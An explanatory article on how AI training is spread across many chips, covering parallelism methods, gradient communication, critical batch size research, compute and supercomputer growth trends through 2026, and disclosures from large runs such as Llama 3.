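In a pipeline of eight stages, each stage is idle 47% of the time when the training batch is split into 8 pieces, and 11% of the time when it is split into 56. A newer schedule postpones calculations that no other stage is waiting for, and can remove the idle time with 2p − 1 pieces, where p is the number of stages.

Expert parallelism is possible only in models whose layers contain several alternative sets of parameters, called experts. A small part of the model, the router, assigns each token to an expert. If the experts are on different chips, the token's activations must be sent to the chip that holds the assigned expert. This traffic is also light when each token goes to a single expert, but if the router sends more tokens to some experts than to others, some chips are overloaded while others are idle.

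Large training runs combine these methods. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated which combination minimizes total traffic for a fixed batch size and a fixed model without experts. When a large cluster grows to 16 times as many GPUs, the best combination doubles the data parallelism, doubles the number of pipeline stages and quadruples the tensor parallelism. Other limits change the exact proportions.

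One of those limits is the speed of the chip's own memory. In the time an H100 takes to load one byte from its main memory, it can do about 300 multiplications and additions on 8-bit numbers. To keep the chip busy when it multiplies two square matrices, each matrix must be at least about 900 numbers on a side. Each further split of the work among chips makes the matrices smaller, and when they are much smaller than this, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

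### Adding up the gradients

Suppose N chips each have a gradient with P numbers, and every chip needs the sum of these gradients. If all the others sent their gradients to one chip, it would receive (N − 1) × P numbers, which would soon be more than it could handle as chips were added.

A better method is to cut the gradient into N equal parts and make each chip responsible for one part. Each chip first receives its part from the N − 1 others and adds up the values, which takes (N − 1)/N × P numbers. It then receives the finished totals for the other N − 1 parts, which takes the same amount again. Each chip therefore receives

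2(N − 1)/N numbers per parameter

This comes to 1.5 with four chips and 1.99 with 256, and it never reaches 2.

No method that sends partial sums from chip to chip can do better on average. For a single parameter, it takes at least N − 1 messages to bring the contributions of N chips together, and then only one chip has the total. The other N − 1 chips each need at least one more message. That makes 2(N − 1) messages, shared among N chips. (A network switch that does some of the adding itself can roughly halve what the chips receive.)

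The amount of data each chip receives hardly grows with the number of chips, although the number of rounds of messages can. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of adding up gradients on 32 servers. Passing parts of the gradients around a ring took 62 rounds, while exchanging them between pairs of servers at growing distances took 10 and was three times as fast. GF11's programmers had found the same thing earlier.

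Goyal and colleagues at Facebook also calculated how fast a network they needed. Their model had about 25 million parameters, or 100 megabytes, so each server had to receive about 200 megabytes per step. The servers could send the gradient of one layer while computing the next, so the transfer could happen during the backward pass, which took 120 milliseconds. This required about 15 gigabits a second, including overhead, and their network provided 50.

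In data parallelism, chips exchange gradients at each step, and the gradient is the same size whether a chip has processed one example or a thousand. Each chip therefore needs enough examples per step to make the exchange worthwhile, so a laboratory that doubles the number of chips normally doubles the batch too. Pipelines also need large batches, because engineers have to split each batch into many pieces. The number of chips a run can use depends heavily on how large the batch can get before a larger one stops helping the model.

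### ImageNet in one hour

Goyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. With 8 GPUs and a batch of 256 images, 90 passes through the data took 29 hours. With 256 GPUs and a batch of 8,192, the same number of passes took one hour. The speedup was about 90% of the ideal.

With the large batch, the network trained for only about 14,000 steps instead of 450,000. Goyal and colleagues compensated by multiplying the learning rate, which determines how far the parameters move in each step, by the same factor as the batch size. If the gradient hardly changes during 32 small steps, one step 32 times as long leads to nearly the same place. The gradient changes quickly early in training, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the training data.

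The network trained with the large batch misclassified 23.74% of the test images, compared with 23.60% for the small batch. The large-batch error rose to 24.84% without the gradual start, and to 41.67% with the original learning rate. Someone who had tried only the original learning rate would have concluded that large batches do not work.

The error stayed about the same for batches from 64 to 8,192 images and then began to rise. Beyond 65,536 images, training failed. Goyal and colleagues tested the largest batches on a single server, which added up many small gradients before each update, so communication between servers did not cause the limit.

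Five months later, Akiba and Suzuki (2017) reported in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* that they had done the 90 passes in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs of the same type, using a batch of about 32,000 and a different method for the early steps. Both runs took about 256 GPU-hours, so using four times as many chips barely reduced efficiency. But their network classified 74.9% of the images correctly, compared with 76.3% for Goyal and colleagues' network.

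These tests set a strict standard because they fixed the number of passes through the training data. A network that needed 100 passes instead of 90 with a batch of 16,384 would count as a failure, even though it would take far fewer steps than with a small batch and finish sooner on a large enough machine.

### Steps to a target

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, set a target error on data the model had not seen, instead of fixing the number of passes through the training data. They then counted the steps needed to reach that target with each batch size. On an ideal machine, a step takes the same time whatever the batch size, so the number of steps determines the training time.

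Shallue and colleagues, at Google, tested 35 workloads, each a combination of a model, a data set and a training algorithm. They tuned the learning rate and similar settings separately for each batch size, because using the same settings throughout might have favoured one batch size over another. This required training about 370 models for each pairing of workload and batch size, and 168,160 in all.

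All the workloads went through the same three regimes as the batch grew. At first, doubling the batch halved the number of training steps. Then each doubling saved less, and eventually a larger batch saved no steps. Adding chips to process a larger batch therefore speeds up training almost proportionally in the first regime and not at all in the third.

The batch size at which the gains ended varied enormously between workloads. Training with momentum, which carries part of the previous steps' movement into the next one, benefited from much larger batches than training without it. The data set usually mattered less than the model or the training algorithm. Larger data sets did not consistently make larger batches useful, and wider models did so only sometimes.

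Shallue and colleagues also found no evidence for the claim, made in several earlier papers, that large batches necessarily produce worse models. Some of those papers used a learning rate tuned for a small batch and then adjusted by a rule for larger ones. Others fixed the number of passes through the data, which gives a large batch fewer training steps. These choices explained much of the disagreement.

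### The critical batch size

A batch is a sample, so its gradient only estimates the gradient over all possible data. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes each training step about twice as useful. But once batches are very large, any two give nearly the same gradient, and making the batch larger barely improves the step.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this idea into a formula. For a batch of size B, they derived the improvement from the best possible single step as

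improvement = largest possible improvement / (1 + noise scale / B)

In its simplest form, the noise scale is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters and divided by the squared length of the true gradient. The derivation treats the error as a quadratic function near the current parameters and assumes an ideal learning rate. McCandlish and colleagues admitted that it rests on "many unfounded assumptions".

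If the same relation holds on average over a whole training run, the number of steps S needed to reach a given result is

S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit/B)

Here Smin is the number of steps with an unlimited batch, and Bcrit is the critical batch size. The amount of data, E, is the batch size times the number of steps. Its minimum, Emin, is Smin × Bcrit, so

E = Emin × (1 + B/Bcrit)

Subtracting 1 from S/Smin leaves Bcrit/B, and subtracting 1 from E/Emin leaves B/Bcrit. The product of the two is always 1:

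(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1, with Bcrit = Emin/Smin

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data.

Suppose a language model needs at least 100,000 steps and at least 1 trillion tokens. Its critical batch size is then 10 million tokens, and the formula gives these choices:

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Data processed (tokens) |
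|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,100,000 | 1.1 trillion |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 2 trillion |
| 40 million | 125,000 | 5 trillion |
| 100 million | 110,000 | 11 trillion |

If each copy of the model runs on eight chips and processes one text of 4,096 tokens per step, a batch of 10 million tokens occupies about 20,000 chips, and a batch of 40 million about 78,000. If steps take equally long at both batch sizes, using four times as many chips makes training only 1.6 times as fast and requires 2.5 times as much computation. A company in a hurry might accept this, but increasing the batch to 100 million tokens would require another 2.2-fold increase in computation to shorten training by a further 12%.

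The first equation can be written as S = Smin + Emin/B, which has the same form as Amdahl's law. Smin corresponds to the serial part of a program and Emin/B to the parallel part. Gustafson's reply to Amdahl therefore holds for training only if Smin stays roughly the same as companies train on more data.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image recognition, language and games, and it fitted most of their runs well. The critical batch sizes ranged from 20, for a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to many thousands for ImageNet. For an agent that learned to play the team game Dota 2 by trial and error, measuring the critical batch size would have taken too much computation, but the noise scale was at least 10 million observations.

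They also found that the noise scale, which takes little computation to measure in a single run, usually predicted the critical batch size to within a factor of ten or so. Both typically rose tenfold or more during training. Early on, almost any batch gives roughly the right direction for updating the model, but the errors that remain later are rarer and more varied. In tests with language models of different sizes, the noise scale depended on how well a model had learned to perform and hardly at all on its number of parameters.

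### Data, model size or loss

Researchers measure a language model's quality by its loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law in which the critical batch size depends on the loss alone. But developers usually train larger models on more data and reach a lower loss. Because model size, amount of data and loss change together, any of them could be the reason larger batches work.

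Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated them with models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the batch that needs 20% more data than ideal scaling would. When they increased model size and data together, it grew roughly as the square root of either. When they kept the data at 3.07 billion tokens, an eightfold larger model raised it by only about 20%, according to their fitted curve. When they kept the model at 302 million parameters and changed only the amount of data, it grew about as fast as when both increased:

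critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the number of training tokens and the result is also in tokens. This is strong evidence against loss as the cause. Larger models reach a lower loss on the same data, and if loss were what mattered, they should have been able to use much larger batches.

In *Power Lines* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at Cerebras, which makes AI chips, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They trained about 400 models with up to 3.3 billion parameters. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so they must choose the run's length in advance and cannot stop whenever the model reaches a target loss. Zhang and colleagues had avoided this problem by keeping the rate constant and averaging the parameters over time. Bergsma and colleagues instead completed runs of several lengths for each batch size, drew a curve through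 the final losses, and read off how much data each batch size needed to reach the target.

Their critical batch sizes formed separate lines for different models when plotted against loss, but fell close to a single line when plotted against the amount of data. That line had an exponent of 0.46, or about 0.5 when the fit included the larger runs. The critical batch sizes looked very different from those of Zhang and colleagues, mostly because the two groups defined the term differently. By McCandlish and colleagues' formula, the batch size at which training needs 20% more data is a fifth of the size at which it needs twice as much. After that conversion, the coefficients of the two laws differ by 19%.

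Bergsma and colleagues also compared their law with an earlier experiment on BERT, a Google language model. The law gives a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for BERT's 85 billion tokens of training data. The earlier researchers trained BERT efficiently with a batch of 4 million tokens, but saw no speedup when they doubled the batch from 8.4 million to 16.8 million.

Other researchers soon used these results to choose their settings. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes experiments with 1 billion to 152 billion tokens in which the batch was at least 20% smaller than the size given by Zhang and colleagues' law.

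Under a square-root law, Gustafson's reply is about half true for data parallelism. With 100 times as much data, the critical batch size grows tenfold, so a company can use ten times as many copies of the model. But the minimum number of steps, Smin, is the minimum data divided by the critical batch size, so it also grows tenfold, and training takes longer unless each step is made faster.

Training a smaller model on more data is one way to use more chips. In Bergsma and colleagues' tests with large batches, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter did better for its time and compute than a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The smaller model's steps were faster, and training on more data allowed larger batches.

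### Changes during a run

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the limit changes during training. They took copies of OLMo, an open language model, saved at different points in its training, and continued training each copy for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They then looked for the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the others. Because each test was short, they could study models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

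The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 texts of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models, which is further evidence that model size matters little. The noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same pattern over time. McCandlish and colleagues' shortcut therefore seems unreliable for modern language models, although Bergsma and colleagues found that the formula for steps and data still fits well.

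Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch twice during training, from 1,024 texts to 4,096. The model took 43% fewer steps than one that kept the small batch throughout, and after a final stage of 50 billion tokens its loss was 2.543, compared with 2.549 for the small-batch model. A third model, which used the large batch from the beginning, took 75% fewer steps than the small-batch model and ended with a loss of 2.551.

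All three losses are within the 0.01 margin that Merrill and colleagues treated as a tie in their other tests, and there was only one run of each kind. By that standard, the constant large batch offered the best tradeoff. Another measure, based on the correct answers to standard test questions, gives reason for more caution. The small-batch model scored best on it, at 1.000 (lower is better), followed by the growing batch at 1.008 and the large batch at 1.019.

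### Extrapolating to the largest runs

The levelling-off is hard to reconcile with the square-root law. If the limit on useful batch size stops growing during a run, its average over longer and longer runs must level off too. Merrill and colleagues showed that if the limit keeps rising as the square root of the tokens processed, whole runs also follow a square-root law, and if it rises logarithmically, they follow a logarithmic one. They could not tell which kind of growth was right.

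The two results are compatible over the measured range. The tests on the 7-billion-parameter model extended to about 2 trillion tokens, where the two square-root laws, both with the 20% definition, give batches of 9 million and 14 million tokens. These are close to the 17 million at which Merrill and colleagues' curve levelled off. But for the 23.8 trillion tokens of Reflection AI's Beam, the laws give 29 million and 44 million. The number of model copies that could work efficiently on such a run is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, even if the definitions match.

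Bergsma and colleagues compared more than two batch sizes only for runs of up to about 140 billion tokens, and Beam's training was about 170 times longer. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) leaves the effect of data on the critical batch size to future work because the experiments are costly, and *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) makes a similar point about the batch size that gives the lowest loss. Theory is of little help in extrapolating these results to longer runs. According to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), a recent derivation reproduces the observed pattern, but only for very wide models and a simple kind of curve fitting.

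The training algorithm may also change the limit, as Shallue and colleagues found with momentum. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* tests a newer way of updating the parameters. When a model was trained this way on 10.4 billion tokens, its loss varied by no more than 0.004 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. In Bergsma and colleagues' tests with the usual algorithm and a similar amount of data, the loss rose by 0.027 over the same range. The models and data were different, so the algorithm may not explain the whole gap, but a better algorithm could make more chips useful without any change in hardware.

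The number of chips a training run can use can also depend on what the developer wants from the model. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) describes models that predict what a customer will do next. Their critical batch size was about 570 examples when measured by loss, but only about a third of that when measured by how well the models ranked the most likely choices. The large language-model studies used loss, and a batch size that doesn't harm loss may still harm some skills.

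These experiments all measure training time in steps rather than hours. Zhang and colleagues simulated large batches by adding up gradients from smaller ones, and Bergsma and colleagues left out communication delays and memory limits. On a real machine, more data parallelism may therefore stop speeding up training well before the critical batch size. However, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism can spread each copy of the model over more chips. None of the language models in the three main studies were mixture-of-experts models, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it an open question whether models with many experts can use larger batches.

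Forecasts of the largest possible training run depend strongly on these uncertain exponents. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size depends on loss, so a thousandfold increase in training compute allows a batch only about 3 times as large. If the critical batch size instead grows as the amount of training data to the power of 0.47, and developers increase data and model size in equal proportion, the batch can be about 5 times as large. A steeper law that other researchers fitted directly to compute would allow a batch about 10 times as large.

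## Records of machines and training runs, 2010 to 2026

The experiments on batch size estimate how many chips a training run could use. Researchers collect published details of individual models and machines to find out how many chips developers have actually used and how fast that number has grown.

### OpenAI's count of 15 systems

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, contains the best-known early estimate of the growth in training compute. They chose 15 systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were described in enough detail to calculate how much. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, in 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold a year.

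Amodei and Hernandez counted a network's operations directly where they could, and otherwise estimated from the hardware and an assumed utilization, usually 33%. For AlexNet, the first method gives 4.7×10^17 FLOP and the second 5.0×10^17. They aimed to be right only to within a factor of two or three, which is good enough when the total growth is 300,000-fold. Some estimates needed bolder guesses. They knew that one translation system had trained on 96 GPUs for nine days, but the version in public use had been trained on far more data, so they multiplied the result by about 32, the geometric midpoint of a range from 10 to 100.

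The number of chips used for training grew in stages. From 2012 to 2014 most large results came from one to eight GPUs, because few laboratories could train on more. From 2014 to 2016 researchers used 10 to 100, but adding data parallelism brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017 much larger batches, TPUs, faster links and methods that run many networks in parallel made it practical to use more chips.

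One of these methods was architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of small networks to find a good design. The largest example in the dataset used 800 GPUs for 28 days. Compared with AlexNet, it used 400 times as many chips, each 2.7 times as fast, and ran five times as long, for about 5,400 times the compute. This supports Amodei and Hernandez's view that the growth came mainly from using more chips in parallel. But the 800 GPUs trained 12,800 separate networks, so the example doesn't show that a single network could have used them all at once. AlphaGo Zero's work was also easy to divide, since it could play many games against itself at the same time.

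The 15 systems are also the heaviest users of compute, and influential research often needed much less. Most language models since 2017 have used the transformer design introduced that year, and training the original transformer took less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959. The compute used to train them doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly as fast as chips improved. These older estimates are accurate only to about a factor of ten, but that is enough to show that growth sped up sharply around 2012. Booms and slumps in enthusiasm for AI had little visible effect on the trend before 2012.

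### A slower rate from more systems

Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs stalled almost immediately, although Amodei and Hernandez had thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) cite Alex Lyzhov's comparison, in which GPT-3, the language model that used the most training compute in 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. At the earlier rate it would have used more than 500 times as much.

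Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted separate trends to groups of them. The table lists their results alongside the other estimates.

| Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 early systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| OpenAI's 15 systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| 72 regular-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
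| 16 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
| Five largest language models at any time | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

For the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's. The lower rate comes from later years and from how one treats a few exceptionally large systems.

Sevilla and colleagues proposed that a separate class of large-scale models appeared in late 2015, when big companies began to spend far more than everyone else. These models started with about 100 times as much training compute as the rest, and their compute then grew more slowly. The researchers sorted models into the two classes by intuition, then found a statistical threshold that justified the choice. They were not confident in the distinction and warned that the slower growth of the large models might be noise.

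Later models suggest that the large-scale trend, at 2.3 times a year, understated the growth in training compute. The trend ended at about 8×10^23 FLOP in early 2022 and would have reached 1.4×10^25 by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, some 36 times as much. The simplest explanation is that DeepMind ran its Go programs at a scale that other developers took several years to match. Those programs made growth look too fast in OpenAI's data, where they came near the end, and too slow in the large-scale trend, where they came near the beginning. Growth of four to five times a year fits the whole period since 2010 better than either trend does.

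### The largest machines, from Summit to Colossus

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on machines rather than training runs. They ran automated web searches for every 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025, used a language model to pick out possible machines from more than 20,000 websites, and then looked up the details. They also drew on company announcements, the Top500 list and earlier datasets. They included a machine only if it had AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the peak performance of the leading AI supercomputer of its time.

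The main trends are based on 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Their peak performance on 16-bit numbers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. AI chips in general improved by a factor of only 1.38 a year, but performance per chip grew faster in the leading machines because their owners kept switching to the newest chips.

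Bell's yearly growth factors from 1992 were 1.6 for better chips and 1.36 for more parallelism. The chips in leading machines have improved at about the same rate since 2019 as in Bell's period, and the faster growth since then comes from using more of them. The comparison is rough, because Bell measured real programs and Pilz and colleagues measured peak speeds.

Companies accounted for most of the growth in the number of chips. The performance of their leading machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, while that of leading government and university machines grew by a factor of 1.9, almost entirely because of better chips. When each chip's performance is measured in its fastest number format, the number of chips in the government and university machines grew only 11% a year, and the statistical uncertainty is large enough that it may not have grown at all.

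Pilz and colleagues also compare AI supercomputers with the largest conventional supercomputer, whose performance they estimate grew by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023. This seems too low. The record on the standard linear-equations test rose from 143 billion FLOP/s in May 1994 to about 1.2 quintillion in 2023, a factor of 1.7 a year. AI supercomputers still grew faster, but by a smaller margin than the 1.45 estimate implies.

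Comparing the leading machines at the start and end of the period gives a different result from the fitted trend. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In March 2025 it was Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis with Nvidia's H100 chips and the similar H200.

| | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 1.4 times |
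| 16-bit peak per chip (FLOP/s) | 1.25×10^14 | about 10^15 | 1.4 times |
| 16-bit peak of the machine (FLOP/s) | 3.5×10^18 | 2.0×10^20 | 1.9 times |
| Power | 13 MW | about 300 MW | 1.7 times |

(A footnote by Pilz and colleagues misprints Summit's peak as 3.5×10^19, although their main text correctly describes Colossus as more than 50 times as fast.)

Colossus had about 57 times Summit's peak performance. At 2.5 times a year, peak performance would have grown about 285 times over the same six years and two months. Counting back from Colossus at that rate gives 7×10^17 FLOP/s for January 2019, a fifth of Summit's actual peak. Summit is not among the 57 machines in the fit because it began operating in 2018. It was also far larger than most of the machines that joined the top ten in the following years.

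Pilz and colleagues don't know whether they missed other large machines from around 2019, or whether Summit and a few contemporaries remained the largest until 2021. Summit was mainly a scientific computer that ran many kinds of programs, so the fitted rate better describes the growth of machines that companies built for AI, while 1.9 times a year describes the growth of the largest machine of any kind. The number of chips grew more slowly still when measured from an earlier date. Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer from 2013, already had 48,000 chips of a kind that Pilz and colleagues count, so the largest number in one machine only quadrupled in about twelve years.

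### Why training compute grew faster than the machines

Training compute for the largest models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, according to an earlier estimate that Pilz and colleagues use. If machine performance had grown by a factor of only 2.5 a year, the ratio of training compute to machine performance would have risen more than 20-fold in those six years.

The gap is smaller when counting only the machines that trained the largest models. Companies owned nearly all of these, and the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. Developers also moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and partly on to 8-bit numbers. Counting each chip's speed in its fastest format raises the growth of company machines to a factor of 3.0 a year. The change of format adds about a factor of two over the whole period.

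The rest comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 language models that had been among the five largest when their developers released them, and found that training time had grown 1.4 times a year since 2020. Putting the factors together gives

1.83 (number of chips) × 1.65 (speed per chip) × 1.4 (training time) ≈ 4.2 times a year

On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 42% of this growth, faster chips for 35% and longer runs for 23%. Epoch AI puts the contribution of longer runs since 2018 higher, at about a third.

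The calculation assumes that the largest runs used a constant share of the largest machines and achieved constant utilization. Pilz and colleagues checked this by estimating the peak speed each of the largest runs needed, assuming 40% utilization. The required speed grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, compared with 3.0 for the speed of the machines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found that the largest company machine was consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training run required. Companies used the spare capacity for experiments, other models and serving users, or left it idle.

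Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 5 times a year (90% confidence interval 4 to 6) leaves a factor of about 1.2 a year unexplained. One of the estimates may be wrong, or the largest runs may have used a growing share of the largest machines, which the tenfold spare capacity would have allowed.

Grok 4 used about a billion times as much training compute as AlexNet, which means compute grew about fivefold a year for nearly 13 years. If xAI used all 200,000 chips of Colossus at 40% utilization, the training took about 72 days. Under those assumptions, the billionfold increase is the product of 100,000 times as many chips, a speedup of about 630 times per chip, and a factor of 16 from longer training and higher utilization. Parallelism would be by far the largest factor, but nobody outside xAI knows how many of the chips worked on the model at any one time.

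### Data centers and chip sales to late 2026

Since Colossus, several companies have built larger sites. Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images, building permits and company statements, and usually estimates computing capacity from a site's power supply and the efficiency of its chips. These are some of the record holders:

| Date | Largest known data center | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
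| September 2024 | Colossus, later called Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, enlarged | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon's New Carlisle site, used by Anthropic | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, enlarged | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta's Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |

In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted a line to the existing records and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The fit covers less than two years and about ten data points, each with an uncertain date and size. When the analysts randomly varied the data by plausible amounts, the growth rate mostly fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The line has stayed close to later estimates. It gives about 1.35 million H100-equivalents for November, a little less than the latest estimate for Colossus 2, owned by xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing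 the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had forecast 1.4 million for the site in 2026.

H100-equivalents overstate the growth in the number of processors, because each newer chip counts as more than one H100. If all of Colossus 2's chips were like those Reflection AI used, with a 16-bit peak of 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s, it would need about 660,000 of them. That is 3.3 times as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025, for 7.5 times the capacity.

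The ranking also depends on the unit. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, New Carlisle is ahead of Colossus 2, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment compared with 946. About one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so their order could easily be wrong. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power has doubled only every ten months since mid-2024. Capacity can grow faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. The two doubling times imply that work per watt has improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Pilz and colleagues found a factor of 1.34 a year up to 2025.

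Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within about 10 kilometres, and have the same operator or hardware owner. They count as one even if no network connects them. A company may divide a site among many jobs, or link several sites for one training run, though this is still uncommon. The 1.5 million is therefore not the size of any known training run.

Chip sales give a broader view, since they include chips in small and unknown data centers. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and the arrival of the H100 led to a rush of orders. Epoch AI reports that it has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI also sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between two generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of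 its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were also faster. This exceeded the capacity of Colossus 2.

The record for a single site appears to have grown faster than sales, but the difference may not be real, because the plausible range for the record's growth includes 2.5 times a year, the growth rate of sales. If it is real, companies are concentrating a larger share of their chips in a few places.

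### Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one large training run in unusual detail. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 language model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The run took 3.8×10^25 FLOP and used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs.

The eight GPUs in each server split every layer of the model between them by tensor parallelism. Sixteen servers formed a pipeline, so each copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. Meta ran 128 copies on different data, using 16,384 GPUs in total. For the final stage of training, on texts of up to 131,072 tokens, Meta also split each text among 16 groups of GPUs and cut the number of copies to eight.

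| GPUs | Text length (tokens) | FLOP/s per GPU | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 4.3×10^14 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 4.0×10^14 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 3.8×10^14 | 38% |

Doubling the number of GPUs made training 1.86 times as fast. Meta attributed the shortfall to keeping the batch at 16 million tokens, which left each copy of the model with 16 texts per step instead of 32, and so less work to fill its pipeline. A larger batch would have avoided this. It might not have harmed the model, because the two square-root laws for the critical batch size, extrapolated to 15.6 trillion training tokens, give about 24 million and 36 million tokens.

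Meta increased the batch size during training, from 4 million tokens to 8 million very early on, and then to the full 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. Merrill and colleagues later found in experiments that the useful batch size rises quickly at first, which supports this kind of schedule.

The run stopped 466 times in a 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for instance to update software, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Hardware caused or probably caused 78% of the unexpected stops, and GPU problems alone accounted for more than half of them. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software handled nearly all the restarts and only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

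The machine's speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat. When all the GPUs paused at once to wait for a message or save the model, the data center's power draw could change by tens of megawatts.

If chips fail independently and at the same rate, a run on 200,000 GPUs would stop about every 15 minutes. Restarting the whole run each time would be impractical, so a developer would have to either replace failed servers while the other copies of the model kept running or make the hardware more reliable. Early parallel machines had a similar problem with a few hundred processors. GF11, for example, once ran with more than a third of its processors out of action.

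### Later disclosures

Few developers have described a run of Llama 3's size since then. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a smaller run by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 54 days. That is roughly 3.3×10^24 FLOP, at 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so 17% is an equally valid figure for utilization.

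Reflection AI's Beam, from 2026, needed about the same training compute as DeepSeek's model. Its 6,144 GPUs were newer and more than twice as fast, but the run used about 2.5 times as much peak capacity. It had lower utilization and lost more time to interruptions. Beam's training stopped once every 31,000 GPU-hours, compared with about once every 46,000 for Llama 3, including planned stops, although the two companies may have counted differently.

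These runs suggest that peak performance has become a less reliable guide to a machine's actual performance. Pilz and colleagues assumed 40% utilization for every year, which fits Llama 3 but is about twice the averages for Beam and the European model EngGPT2. The developers of Beam and EngGPT2 had less experience with very large runs, so the leading laboratories may do better. Even if utilization at those laboratories had halved over six years, assuming it was constant would overstate yearly growth by only about 12%.

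### Missing machines and changing units

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found about 43% of Meta's chips, none of Apple's, and less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google had little reason to advertise because it did not sell them. For about half of the 25 largest known training runs, they found a machine that could have done the work, but they found official confirmation for only a third of the runs.

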